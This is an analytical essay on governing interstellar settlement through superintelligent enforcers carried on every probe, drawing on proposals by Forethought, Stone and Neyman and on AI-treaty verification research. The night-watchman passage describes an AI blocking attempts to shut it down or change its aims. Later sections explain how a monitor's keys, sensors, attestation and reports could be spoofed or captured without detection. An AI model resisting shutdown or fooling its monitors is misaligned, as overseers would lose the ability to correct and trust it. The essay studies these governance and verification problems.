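Small trials also reveal common failures much more readily than rare ones. If a thousand habitats went a century without a disaster, people could be 95% confident that the risk was below 0.3% per habitat per century, but that limit is still tens of billions of times the allowance for a fully settled galaxy. If some experiment requires a star's whole output, no earlier step will show how people behave when they can perform it. The method also depends on people giving resources back after a bad result, and on a launch ban that holds until the last step.

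### What each control gives up

| Control | Main sacrifice | Enforcer needed at the destination? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban or delay | Everything beyond the solar system while it lasts, including safe refuges | No, but a strict one at home |
| Common constitution | Some of the descendants' freedom to change the rules | Yes |
| Settlements without people | The lives that people could have lived there | Yes, to watch the machines |
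| Low-technology settlements | Science, medicine and the ability to leave | Yes, to prevent reinvention |
| Virtual worlds | Any influence over the world outside | Yes, and the machines that run the worlds would fill that role |
| Guardrails | Some research and industry | Yes, unless nobody could remove the guardrails |
| Fetching resources | Independent societies, and centuries of waiting for cargo | Yes, if the machines can copy themselves |
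| Stepwise expansion | Decades or centuries of delay | Only after people leave the solar system |

A delay combined with stepwise trials looks like the best option, because people can reverse both and neither requires them to decide now how anyone should live around another star. Neither helps once ships start to leave, and nearly all the remaining controls need someone or something at the destination to enforce them. The authorities can still inspect that enforcer before it leaves, and Forethought suggests putting one on every probe.

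## An enforcer resident in every settlement

An enforcer that arrives with the settlers can respond to a violation without waiting for news or sending a fleet. It also has to be strong enough to overrule everyone in the settlement, so the people who propose such enforcers try to give them few duties, though they disagree about which ones.

### Stone's six requirements

In his June 2025 post, Stone listed what a system of government would need in order to prevent galaxy-wide catastrophes. It would have to:

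1. spread ahead of settlers, or at least with them, to everywhere they could go;
2. be impossible to overthrow, manipulate, sidestep or avoid;
3. know every possible way to cause such a catastrophe, or to cause suffering on an astronomical scale;
4. be able to observe any activity that might lead to either;
5. have the power to stop anyone from causing them;
6. find emerging alien civilisations and join or work with them, so that the other requirements still hold.

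Stone said that a system with this much knowledge and power would be close to a god. He concluded that people might have to build a superintelligence before they settled other stars, and admitted that the result sounded authoritarian. He wanted the system to prevent suffering too, because he thinks a civilisation trapped in it forever would be worse than a dead one. He suggested a back door that would let someone end the civilisation if the system failed to prevent such suffering. That seems a bad idea, because a single false alarm in one settlement could destroy all the others.

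The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that people would probably find some way to enforce laws, such as "having AI monitors travel with people and force them not to do stuff". He meant this as a reason for optimism, but it describes much the same system as Stone's list. A monitor that can force settlers to obey must still be stronger than they are, and somebody must tell it what to forbid.

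Forethought credits Avi Parrack's longer comment on Stone's post with an early version of its own idea. Parrack had long opposed strong space governance for fear of tyranny, but came to think that settlements might otherwise be able to commit atrocities behind defences that nobody could break. No enforcer would be needed if good societies reliably outcompeted bad ones, but Parrack thought this unlikely. Parrack proposed giving the means of force to "servant angels", AI systems with great power but tight limits on what they may do. People would keep their wealth and freedom but would no longer control the means of force.

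### Nozick's minimal state and Neyman's night watchman

The name "nightwatchman" comes from the night-watchman state, an idea in political philosophy that the American philosopher Robert Nozick popularised. Such a state protects people from violence and theft, enforces their contracts and defends them against foreign attack. It also prevents anyone else from building a force that could stop it, for example by disbanding private militias. It does nothing more, and Nozick argued that any larger state would violate people's rights. A night-watchman state can protect property only once it is clear who owns what, which is a difficulty in space because nobody yet owns any stars.

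In July 2025, Neyman's *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* applied the idea to the whole Earth. He imagines the United States and China racing to build superintelligence, with only a year or two between AI that assists people and AI that far exceeds them. He assumes that researchers have learned how to make AI systems reliably do what their designers intend. Even so, a country falling behind might start a war, or terrorists might use AI to engineer a virus. Neyman proposes that a leading country or coalition build one superintelligence whose job is to keep the peace. He credits a similar idea to Drexler and Dalrymple, and a reader saw a resemblance to the "Security Services" in one of Drexler's technical reports.

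The night watchman would prevent invasions, genocide and large-scale bioterrorism. For example, if Russia prepared to invade Poland, the night watchman would warn Russia that the invasion would fail. If Russia went ahead, it would destroy the invading force's weapons without injuring anyone. It would watch the world only as closely as these duties required. It would also block attempts to shut it down or change its aims, except through a procedure agreed in advance.

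Other superintelligences would be the greatest threat to the night watchman's position, so it would stop anyone from training one, or audit the new system to make sure it would not interfere. The night watchman would keep improving itself so that it could safely raise the limit on everyone else's AI. Neyman suggests that it might earn the resources for these improvements in the ordinary economy.

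Governments would still handle ordinary crime, including individual murders, and would make nearly all other decisions. They could even form a world government, as long as nobody coerced them.

Neyman also gives the night watchman some duties that go well beyond keeping the peace. It would block premature claims to space, which he compares to an imaginary treaty of 1700 in which England received the whole Milky Way outside the Earth in exchange for parts of Canada. People today would reject such a treaty because the powers of 1700 could not speak for later generations and did not know what they were giving away. The night watchman would also prevent extortion in negotiations between countries and lock-in, such as a dictatorship using AI to stay in power forever. Preventing lock-in would require intervening in a country's domestic politics, which peacekeeping mostly would not require.

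#### How states would agree to it

Neyman suggests that the major powers would first negotiate a written statement of the night watchman's duties, then observe its training closely enough to be sure that the builders followed the statement and added no back door. He expects a deal to be possible because all of them would benefit from peace during a dangerous period. American states similarly compromised over representation and the slave trade because they all wanted a union. He accepts that a compromise might have to exempt a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In unclear cases, the night watchman could simulate an agreed panel of people and do what they would decide. If countries refused to give it the means to use force, it might have to rely on diplomacy.

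One reader doubted that any major power would give up invasion as a last resort, or agree to ban "underhanded" tactics, because most bargaining depends on leverage over the other side. Another asked what would happen if China sent police officers to Taiwan to arrest people.

Another objection, raised in a comment, is that countries have no existing holdings in space to fall back on if negotiations fail. On Earth, everyone could keep what they have now, and the night watchman would prevent war. In space, if anyone may launch probes, the fastest country gets the most, and if every launch needs unanimous consent, any country can block the others. A government that would lose under the proposed rule might refuse to accept the night watchman. Neyman hopes to leave the division of space to wiser people later, but this objection suggests that countries would need at least an interim rule before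 they signed.

### What AI 2040 proposes

AI Futures Project gives such an answer in the epilogue and space governance supplement to *AI 2040*. The scenario also includes something like Neyman's night watchman. In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the scenario, explains that people give AI systems control over the "sovereignty layer" of government once they are very certain that those systems are trustworthy, perhaps around 2040. Politicians still decide policy, but the AI controls the nuclear missiles and would refuse to launch them for anyone attempting a coup.

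According to Alexander, the team kept the space proposals out of the main text because it feared that descriptions of galaxy auctions would put off Washington policymakers. The supplement discusses how markets and democratic votes could decide which acts to prohibit. It proposes bans on slavery and torture but acknowledges that advanced AI might have to work out exactly what those bans cover.

The supplement suggests a resident enforcer as one way to protect property. In the passage Forethought quotes, the enforcer's only job is to stop a colony from sending probes to seize others' resources. In Forethought's version, the enforcer also prevents galaxy-wide catastrophes and astronomical suffering, which makes the case for having one much stronger.

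### Forethought's design

Forethought argues against a future it calls "galactic anarchy", in which anyone can leave and set up whatever society they like. It quotes the investor Peter Thiel, who saw a "limitless possibility for escape from world politics" in outer space. Under Forethought's proposal, settlers could still choose almost any way of life, but they could not leave without an enforcer.

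#### An enforcer on every probe

Every probe that left the solar system would carry a superintelligent enforcer. Forethought notes that this is slightly stricter than necessary, because a very slow probe, or one that can't copy itself, poses no threat. The first enforcer must be in place before anyone launches a probe that could win a race for space or found a settlement capable of a galaxy-wide catastrophe. Because nobody yet knows how capable a probe must be to do either, Forethought advises against sending probes first and enforcers later. A settlement with a head start might outrun or overpower the enforcers sent after it.

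#### Staying stronger than the settlement

The enforcer would keep a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough strength to overcome all opposition in the settlement. This is easy when the probe lands, because the enforcer can control the first machines, but it becomes harder as the settlement grows. Suppose the enforcer begins with a thousand times the strength of anything the settlers could use against it. If their industry doubles every five years and the enforcer's strength stays the same, they will catch up in about fifty years. The enforcer must therefore either grow with the settlement or prevent the settlers from building anything that could threaten it.

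For this reason, Forethought expects the enforcer to monitor industrial growth and the creation of new superintelligences. Settlers could build their own superintelligence only if it was aligned with the enforcer or unable to interfere with it. This rule resembles Neyman's, but it could be more restrictive in practice because a settlement's nearest potential ally might be years away, whereas a government on Earth that disliked the night watchman's decisions could appeal to other governments.

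#### Control of launches

Every probe leaving a settlement would have to carry a copy of the enforcer, unless the rules exempted harmless craft. The system would then spread as fast as the settlers did, as Stone's list requires. The solar system would have to send only the first enforcers, because each settlement would supply copies for the next. But a single probe that escaped without a copy could start a chain of settlements with no enforcers.

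The enforcer would also stop launches that broke agreed limits on speed or on the number of probes. Such limits could save much of what colonies would waste in Hanson's race. Someone would have to set them before departure, without knowing how much energy future engines would need.

#### Prohibited activities and reliability

The enforcer would prevent prohibited activities inside the settlement. To do this, it or a trusted delegate would probably need to audit how people used computers and other resources. Forethought compares this to "freedom tags", Bostrom's idea for monitoring individuals, but hopes that the enforcer would need to watch only large-scale industrial technology.

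Forethought wants the enforcers to be 100% reliable, and explains in a footnote that the expected number of failures, across all civilisations and the whole future, should be far below one. If enforcers served in 100 billion star systems for a billion years, or 10¹⁸ system-centuries, the chance of failure in each system would have to be far below 10⁻¹⁸ per century. That is more than 100,000 times stricter than Ord's standard of 10⁻¹³ per system per century. Forethought concedes that perfect reliability isn't achievable today, but thinks that backups, error correction and mathematically verified software may allow it.

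#### Contracts, taxes and new rules

People in different star systems could ask their enforcers to monitor a contract and make it binding. In the trade between Earth and Andromeda, Earl would send an offer and Andy would receive it about 2.5 million years later. As soon as Andy accepted, the enforcer in Andromeda could make sure he continued to run copies of Earl. Earl would start his side of the bargain when the acceptance reached him another 2.5 million years later. Andy could not cheat in the meantime, so neither of them would need to be patient enough to care about punishment millions of years away. Earl would only have to trust the enforcer in Andromeda.

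Forethought tentatively adds that enforcers could collect taxes to pay for public goods, such as scientific research, defence against aliens and resources set aside for impartial moral purposes. An enforcer that did this would go beyond Nozick's minimal state, which collects nothing for research or good causes. The enforcers would also accept new rules from legitimate authorities and warnings about newly discovered dangers.

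The design is meant to meet all but the last of Stone's requirements. Forethought doesn't explain how enforcers would deal with an alien civilisation, beyond suggesting that taxes might pay for defence against one.

### A launch towards somebody else's star

In the earlier example, a settlement ten light-years from the Sun wants to seize a nearby star that belongs to a group in the solar system. A fleet from the solar system would arrive thirty years after the seizure. Now suppose that the settlement has an enforcer and the star is one light-year away.

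The settlers begin to build a launcher. If the launcher is large, the enforcer should notice it long before it is ready. The enforcer asks where the probe is going, learns that the star belongs to someone else and forbids the launch. Forethought doesn't say how the enforcer would use force if the settlers ignored the order, but Neyman's sequence of first warning them and then destroying equipment could work here too. The response time falls from thirty years to however long the enforcer takes to decide.

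The settlers may reply that they have bought the star. The enforcer's latest records from the solar system are ten years old, so if the owners agreed to the sale last year, proof will arrive in nine years. If no proof is on its way, the enforcer can ask the owners, but their answer will take twenty years. Waiting seems the better default, because forbidding a legitimate launch delays the settlers by up to twenty years, while permitting a theft may deprive the owners of the star permanently. An honest buyer might still reasonably object to the delay.

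The enforcer could also let the probe leave with a copy of the enforcer on board. After the two-year flight at half the speed of light, the copy could stop the probe from mining or building until proof of the sale arrived, and take control of the probe if it didn't. A copy on board would also stop settlers from changing course after declaring an unclaimed star as their destination. So requiring every probe to carry a copy would by itself provide much of the protection that property needs.

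A secret launch without a copy would be much harder to deal with. If a probe were crossing one light-year at half the speed of light, the enforcer would have less than a year to send something after it. The enforcer could place guards at every nearby star in advance, but then enforcers would expand through space faster than the people they were supposed to watch. It seems better to concentrate on finding launchers before anyone uses them.

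A small telescope that flew past the star and couldn't copy itself wouldn't need an enforcer on board. It might still be trespassing, depending on what the owners' title covers. Somebody would have to decide that in advance or leave it to the enforcer.

### Which duties prevent catastrophe?

Some of these duties are needed to stop one settlement from destroying all the others. The rest might be worthwhile, but they give the enforcer more to decide.

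| Duty | Needed to prevent a galaxy-wide catastrophe? | What the enforcer must judge |
|---|---|---|
| Stop anyone from preparing a catastrophe | Yes | Which experiments and machines are dangerous |
| Put a copy on every dangerous probe | Yes | Whether a probe could found a settlement or attack one |
| Control new superintelligences and armed forces | Yes, or they could defeat the enforcer | Whether they could overpower it |
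| Inspect industry and computing | Yes, where they could hide such preparations | What a factory or program is for |
| Prevent astronomical suffering | Not directly | Which systems can feel, and what they feel |
| Protect ownership of stars | No | Who has a valid title |
| Limit racing | No | How much haste is wasteful |
| Enforce private contracts | No | What the parties meant, and whether they consented |
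| Collect taxes | No | What each person owes, and what counts as a public good |
| Prevent extortion and dictatorship | No | Which uses of power are legitimate |

The necessary duties depend mostly on physics and engineering. They are extremely difficult, and designers may not know all the dangers, but two people with opposite political views could agree on whether a machine can trigger vacuum decay. Most of the optional duties require the enforcer to settle legal or moral disputes, so including them would give many more people a reason to influence its design and rules.

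The hardest case is whether an enforcer should prevent astronomical suffering. A settlement full of miserable minds is a catastrophe for them even if nobody outside is harmed, and it could provoke the mercy killing that Stone fears. But an enforcer that prevented suffering would have to look inside private computations and decide which were conscious, whereas one that prevented only dangerous physics could ignore most of what people did with their computers. On balance, the mandate should probably include this duty, at least for cruelty on a huge scale, but including it makes the mandate much broader.

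Even if people entered every contract voluntarily, an enforcer that upheld them all forever could bind someone to servitude, or bind a settlement's descendants to terms they had never accepted. It would need rules about which contracts not to enforce, as courts have now.

The optional duties also tolerate more mistakes. Forethought points out that a little tax evasion wouldn't end the universe, and suggests lighter monitoring where less is at stake. The same could apply to property, so the settlement might not need to give this work to an agent with overwhelming force. But someone who stole a star beyond the settlement could fortify it, so protecting property might still need the main enforcer's control over launches.

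### Would it make present inequality permanent?

The sharpest criticism of the property duty is about who would own the stars. In the epilogue to *AI 2040*, people receive claims to space and may trade them for assets on Earth, so the rich end up with far more of the universe than everyone else. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* argues that this would make the distribution of wealth when advanced AI arrived permanent.

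The essay argues that more mansions soon stop making anyone's life much better, but more years of life may not lose value in that way. A digital mind needs energy to keep running, so somebody with a thousand galaxies might live about a thousand times as long as somebody with one. The essay also warns that people who expect ownership to become permanent will grab what they can beforehand and oppose safety measures that might delay them. The supplement recognises a similar danger. The epilogue reserves 10% of resources for people who behaved altruistically, but the essay argues that people could easily game such a scheme.

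Buyers might be able to afford many people's shares of the reachable universe, because people who have no immediate use for a galaxy might sell cheaply. *AI 2040* gives a historical example. After the fall of the Soviet Union, ordinary Russians received vouchers for shares in state companies, and many sold them cheaply. Within a decade, a few people controlled much of the economy. A commenter on the essay doubted that there was enough money on Earth to persuade more than a small minority to sell.

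As a partial remedy, the supplement suggests a waiting period before people may sell, and it considers releasing 10% of resources now, 10% after a century, 10% after a millennium and so on. The critic would ban sales altogether, as many countries ban the sale of organs. Alternatively, governments could at first allocate only the space within 1,000 light-years of the Sun and leave each further shell to a later process. This would commit much less than 10%, because that space contains roughly ten million stars, or about one in ten thousand of those in our galaxy alone. A reader objected that people could clone themselves to claim more shares in later rounds. The author would count clones as one person, but large families of loyal children would be harder to deal with.

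*On owning galaxies* rejects the premise that human property would survive, arguing that property depends on force and that a superintelligence would have far more of it than any owner. The Aztecs' title to their gold did not stop the Spanish from taking it. Alexander, whom the essay mentions as perhaps holding the view it attacks, replied that the survival of property was one of many possible scenarios. If AI systems kept following their makers' written instructions as they became superintelligent, and those instructions told them to obey the law, existing property might carry over because nobody had time to replace it. Resident enforcers would make that outcome more likely by supplying the force on which property depends.

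The enforcer could enforce a ban on selling galaxies as easily as a sale, so it would not create the inequality. But it would make a bad allocation much harder to undo. On Earth, people have sometimes corrected unjust holdings through new laws, expropriation or revolution. An unbeatable enforcer would rule out revolution, and would allow new laws or expropriation only if its rules permitted them. This is a good reason to allocate very little before people have had time to think about it.

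Removing property from the mandate wouldn't make the outcome fair either, because whoever started with the most wealth could build the fastest probes and take the most stars.

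## Verifying the settlement, and verifying the monitor

A resident enforcer has to find out what the settlers are doing. People in other settlements also need reason to believe that it is the monitor they agreed to and that it still works. People ten light-years away would receive the same reassuring report from an honest monitor that overlooked a hidden laboratory as from a corrupted one that knew about the laboratory and concealed it.

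### What telescopes can show

Astronomers at another star could estimate a large settlement's total power use from its infrared heat, but they would miss smaller projects. An Earth-like planet gives off about 10¹⁷ watts, so a 10-megawatt factory would add one part in ten billion to its heat. Even a telescope that could separate the planet from its star would have to detect that small a change.

Whether astronomers could see a launch depends on the probe's speed. Accelerating one tonne to half the speed of light takes at least 1.4 × 10¹⁹ joules. Supplying this in a day would take about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ watts, roughly eight times the power humanity now uses. At 1% of the speed of light, the same mass needs about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ joules, which a 140-megawatt power station could supply in a year. Astronomers ten light-years away might therefore see the launch of the faster probe, but probably not the slower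 one.

Telescopes can't show what a computer is computing, because its heat depends on how much power it draws, and very different programs can keep the same processors equally busy. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) concludes that measurements taken at the machine, such as power draw, may distinguish developing an AI model from running one, but are too coarse to enforce rules about particular kinds of development or use.

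### What a monitor on the spot would have to inspect

Forethought thinks the enforcer would plausibly have to monitor every large industrial facility in the star system. The size at which a facility would need monitoring depends on the minimum equipment needed to do serious harm, which nobody yet knows.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) studied a similar problem on Earth, asking whether inspectors could still find undeclared data centres if dangerous AI came to need fewer chips. They measured the data centres' size in H100s, a common AI processor made by Nvidia.

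| Size of site | Power | What an observer sees outside | Data centres worldwide at or above this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on so small a building | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 H100s | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 10,000 to 30,000 |

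Inspectors looking for the smallest data centres would also have to rule out millions of ordinary businesses that use as much electricity. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Inspectors can't fully rule out even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if its owners deliberately hide it. Yet *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require monitoring of as few as 16 H100s, about one six-hundredth of the number that satellites can reliably find.

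Inspectors can avoid much of this search by tracking chips from the factory. One company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and another, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors. If inspectors tracked every new chip, they would have to search only for chips made before the agreement began.

A resident enforcer would be better placed, because it would land with the first machines and could record everything the settlement built from then on. But it would have to keep that record complete for as long as the settlement lasted. Koopmanschap and Barten also expect secret chip factories to become feasible as the chips needed for a violation become simpler. An enforcer would then have to watch small workshops and the tools for building more of them.

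Vacuum decay could make the list even longer. If someone discovered how to trigger it with laboratory equipment, the enforcer might have to inspect every laboratory, including those in people's homes.

### Structured transparency and privacy

Structured transparency means answering an agreed question about some data without revealing the rest. For example, an enforcer might tell a settlement's neighbours that none of the settlement's computers was designing a weapon, without telling them anything else about the programs on those computers. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes the ideal as showing that somebody is following the rules while both sides' most important secrets stay secure.

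Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, outline a way to approximate this between rival states:

1. As a data centre works, its hardware calculates a hash of each record, a short string that would almost certainly be different if anyone changed the record. The inspectors receive the hash but can't reconstruct the record from it.
2. The inspectors later choose some hashes and ask for the records behind them. The owner sends those records, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both sides built and guard.
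3. The neutral centre recalculates the hashes to confirm that the owner has sent the original records, then runs a test on them.
4. Only the result leaves the neutral centre, perhaps just "pass" or "fail".

Inspectors don't have to test everything. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a device that would hash all the data entering or leaving a data centre. If a fraction p of the records is false, k random checks find at least one false record with probability

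1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding a false one. If only one in a trillion is false, inspectors would need about three trillion checks for the same chance. Sampling can therefore catch a violation that takes months of computing, but would probably miss a single forbidden experiment.

Cankaya and colleagues also aim only to stop the results of secret work from leaving the data centre. That aim makes sense if the danger is a new AI model that somebody wants to use elsewhere, but it doesn't protect minds from suffering inside the data centre, because a cruel owner needn't send anything out.

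Forethought accepts that its enforcers would need fairly extensive surveillance, which would make the future worse for people with certain ideas of freedom or privacy. It warns that technology for finding terrorists can also find political dissidents, and says nobody should currently trust a government with such power.

Structured transparency partly answers this objection, because neighbours and officials would learn only the agreed answers. A thousand pass-or-fail answers can reveal at most a thousand bits of information. But one bit is enough to expose a dissident if the question is whether someone has criticised the government, so privacy would depend mainly on who could choose the questions. False alarms would also give the enforcer reason to look more closely at innocent programs. If the settlers ran a billion programs a day and the test wrongly flagged one in a million, that would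 be a thousand innocent programs every day.

Some people would object to any search of their private life, even if the searcher kept nothing, and no technique removes that objection. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting verification to large-scale computing, which uses thousands of high-end chips for months. A settlement could likewise inspect only large facilities, as long as dangerous work required them, and the loss of privacy would then be modest. If the work could be done in a home, the loss would be very serious, and settlers could reasonably demand strong evidence of the danger before accepting that loss.

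### Inspecting the monitor before launch

Before a ship leaves, governments can examine the monitor's instructions, training and chips. In *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, Neyman isn't sure whether such checks could completely reassure rival powers. He thinks they might achieve something "about half as good", with each power mostly trusting the process.

Inspectors could save the training data and code, repeat randomly chosen parts of the training and see whether they got nearly the same results. Baker and colleagues warn that a builder might fake results it never computed, so inspectors would need further tests. A successful check shows that the declared training produced this monitor, but not that the training taught it the right lessons. A neural network contains no written list of its rules, so inspectors have to test how it behaves.

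Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that the science of these tests is still immature. Even with secure hardware and access to the right model, inspectors might not be able to verify many of the properties they care about most.

The chips are also hard to inspect. According to Harack and colleagues, nobody can feasibly check the entire structure of a finished leading-edge chip, and methods that might do so would destroy it. Inspectors could take apart a random sample, but the ship would carry chips they hadn't taken apart. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Ilhan and others, which found that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Such an adversary might replace a component inside the chip's package or alter a few transistors, and nobody could patch the flaw after deployment.

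The parties could make simpler, older types of chip together and watch every step. Such chips would suit a camera or a lock better than a superintelligence that has to stay ahead of a whole settlement.

Inspectors at home could check only the first monitors. Under Forethought's proposal, each settlement copies its enforcer for the next probes, and it would also have to replace chips as they wore out. The original inspectors would never see the new chips. They could compare hashes to check that the software was unchanged, but only if they trusted the hardware that calculated the hashes.

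### Signed records and attestation

A monitor can sign each report with a secret number called a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that someone with the private key signed exactly that report. Baker and colleagues describe chips that would sign certificates recording which program they ran and on which data.

A valid signature shows who sent a report only if nobody has stolen the key, and it doesn't show that the report is true. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a chip that proves its location by how quickly it answers servers around the world. If somebody extracted its key, another device could answer in its place.

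Signatures can help establish when a monitor wrote a report. Suppose people in the solar system broadcast a new random number every day, and a monitor ten light-years away includes the latest one in each report. A report that arrives today should contain the number they broadcast twenty years ago. The monitor can't have signed it before that number arrived, ten years ago, so nobody could have prepared a century of good reports in advance. The monitor could also send home hashes of its full records, so that an inspector could discover if settlers rewrote the records later. Neither method would reveal an entry that was false from the beginning.

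Attestation is evidence that a machine is running particular software. When a processor starts, a protected part of it hashes the software being loaded and signs the hash. A related feature, secure boot, stops the processor from loading unapproved system software. Both assume that the manufacturer built the protected part honestly and that whoever has the chip can't break into that part.

Existing products give little reason for confidence. Baker and colleagues describe a graduate student who used a laptop to break an Intel security module with a high security certification in 2020. Intel reported that 55 vulnerabilities were found in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. Some products have improved, and iPhones have become much harder to break into. But settlers would have physical access to the monitor's chips for centuries and could use the industry of a whole star system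 to study them.

Attestation also works best for software that stays the same. If a monitor learned from experience, its hash would change. Somebody would have to approve each new version, or the attestation would cover only the parts that never changed.

### What a formal proof leaves open

Formal verification proves mathematically that a program meets a written specification for every possible input, whereas testing covers only the inputs that somebody tries. Forethought expects that people will eventually be able to build provably secure AI systems with precisely specified duties. It says it would probably oppose its own proposal if there were no strong guarantees that the enforcers would enforce only the narrow code.

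Suppose the rule is that no probe may leave without a copy of the enforcer. Engineers write a program that controls the launcher and prove that it never sends the firing signal unless a variable called "copy aboard" is true. The program could be flawless and a probe could still leave without a copy:

- A sensor sets the variable by reading an electronic tag. The settlers put the tag on an empty box.
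- The specification covers launchers. The settlers use a mining machine that throws ore into orbit, which the specification doesn't mention.
- The proof assumes that the processor follows its instructions. Somebody has altered the processor.

The proof is still valid in all three cases, because it shows only that the program meets the specification. It does not show that the sensors are accurate, which depends on the equipment, or that the specification prevents the harm, which depends on what people wanted and what the settlers might think of doing.

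Baker and colleagues treat writing good rules as a separate, unsolved problem. For example, a limit on the computing used to train an AI model may not capture the abilities people are worried about, and experts disagree about where to set the limit. The four proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would prohibit training above thresholds ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold difference.

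Nobody has defined "astronomical suffering" or "preparing a catastrophe" precisely enough for a formal proof. Formal verification therefore looks much more promising for small, fixed components, such as the lock on a launcher, than for an enforcer's judgement about which experiments are dangerous. But even a lock that works exactly as specified may open at the wrong time if that judgement is wrong.

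### Why a captured monitor may seem normal

Settlers who wanted to deceive their neighbours could steal the monitor's key, feed it false readings or persuade it that a dangerous project was harmless. If they fooled or persuaded it, its signature would still be genuine and its software might be exactly what the inspectors had approved.

Suppose the neighbours think there is a 1% chance that settlers have captured the monitor. Competent captors would report that nothing is wrong, just as a faithful monitor in a quiet settlement would, so even a thousand such reports should leave the estimate at 1%. If the captors made a noticeable mistake in an average of one report per hundred, 300 normal reports would reduce the estimate to about 0.05%.

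So the neighbours should ask for information that captors would find hard to fake. The monitor could report the settlement's total power use, which the neighbours could compare with the heat they saw through a telescope. This would catch large lies but miss the small laboratory. The designers could also seal the monitor's key in an enclosure that destroys the key if anyone tampers with the enclosure, an approach that Scher and Thiergart describe for AI chips. Tampering would then stop the signed reports. The neighbours would notice ten years later, but they couldn't immediately tell sabotage from a broken transmitter. Separate monitors could check each other much sooner, unless the same captors had deceived them all.

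### How far verification has come on Earth

Governments that want to limit AI by treaty face easier versions of these problems, since their inspectors can travel to a data centre within a day. In a working paper that had not been formally peer reviewed, Baker and colleagues drew on 18 expert interviews to describe six largely independent layers of verification: security features inside chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, sensors that measure quantities such as power, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer is meant to verify compliance on its own, so a cheat would have to defeat all six.

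| What states might use or verify | Possible now? | Estimated time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Yes, but with unclear reliability | Little preparation | Baker and colleagues |
| Inspectors and cameras in data centres | Yes, if the host allows access | Could start immediately | Scher and Thiergart |
| Devices outside the AI chip | Not yet ready | Perhaps several months of focused work | Harack and colleagues |
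| A secure processor added to existing AI chips | Not yet ready | Under two years to design and test one version | Scher and Thiergart |
| New security features inside AI chips | No | Several years, including the time to replace old chips | Harack and colleagues |
| Rules on computing in data centres | No | Yes, after five years of serious effort | Harack and colleagues |
| Rules on AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Still limited after five years | Harack and colleagues |

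These estimates, from 2024 and 2025, are of what governments could do if they tried hard, not forecasts that they will. Scher and Thiergart judged that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of research first. Baker and colleagues thought cheaters could probably get around the chips and attached devices until that research made substantial progress.

Several groups are pursuing hardware-enabled guarantees, in which a secure processor beside the AI chip checks what the chip is doing. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues for open-source hardware because there may be no organisation that every country would trust to look deeply into its AI programmes. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) lists work still to do, including an open-source design for the secure processor and reliable methods for deciding on the spot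 whether a chip's use is allowed. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which followed a workshop with hardware specialists, also concludes that many implementation questions remain open.

Progress in 2026 has mostly meant more detailed designs and a clearer view of the gaps. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration of their traffic-hashing device in a few months. The design does not need a processor that both sides trust, but it assumes that someone physically guards the data centre against hidden connections. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds useful parallels with nuclear inspection, such as counting chips as inspectors count nuclear material, but says that each precedent has significant limitations.

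Finding hidden sites may be the hardest part. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes that nobody had seriously investigated whether inspectors could detect computing clusters under the sea, and assesses searching for them by heat, sound and sight. Baker and colleagues add that few companies know how to build such sites, so a government that hired one would risk the company's staff exposing the project.

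Export controls offer a chance to practise verification. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes checks such as video inspections of data centres, and suggests that experience with them could prepare the way for international agreements. The checks would detect violations but not enforce compliance on their own. Some people also want faster work. *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, a blog post by tomsmilton, quotes an open letter of 28 July 2026 in which more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development.

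The methods closest to ready on Earth would be the least useful in a settlement run by machines. Whistleblowing and interviews work because large AI projects involve many people, any of whom might talk, but a probe might carry nobody. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and expect automation to reduce such numbers. They suggest that AI systems could be trained to report violations instead, but somebody could remove that training or leave it out.

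Scher and Thiergart consider a similar idea, designing AI systems to refuse to break international agreements. They think a few years of substantial research would probably make this feasible for 2024's systems. They say it may be extremely difficult for much more capable systems, for the same reasons that aligning such systems with human intentions is difficult.

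## Can a powerful enforcer be kept to its mandate?

A resident enforcer that passed every inspection at home would still arrive with the means to rule the settlement. Its designers can limit it in three ways. If they limit its power, it can't do much harm whatever it tries. The nuclear inspectors in North Korea, for example, could not have taken over the country. If they limit its mandate, meaning what it is authorised to do, it may have great power but no permission to use most of it. If they limit its goals, it has no reason to do anything outside its job, just as a chess program aims only to win.

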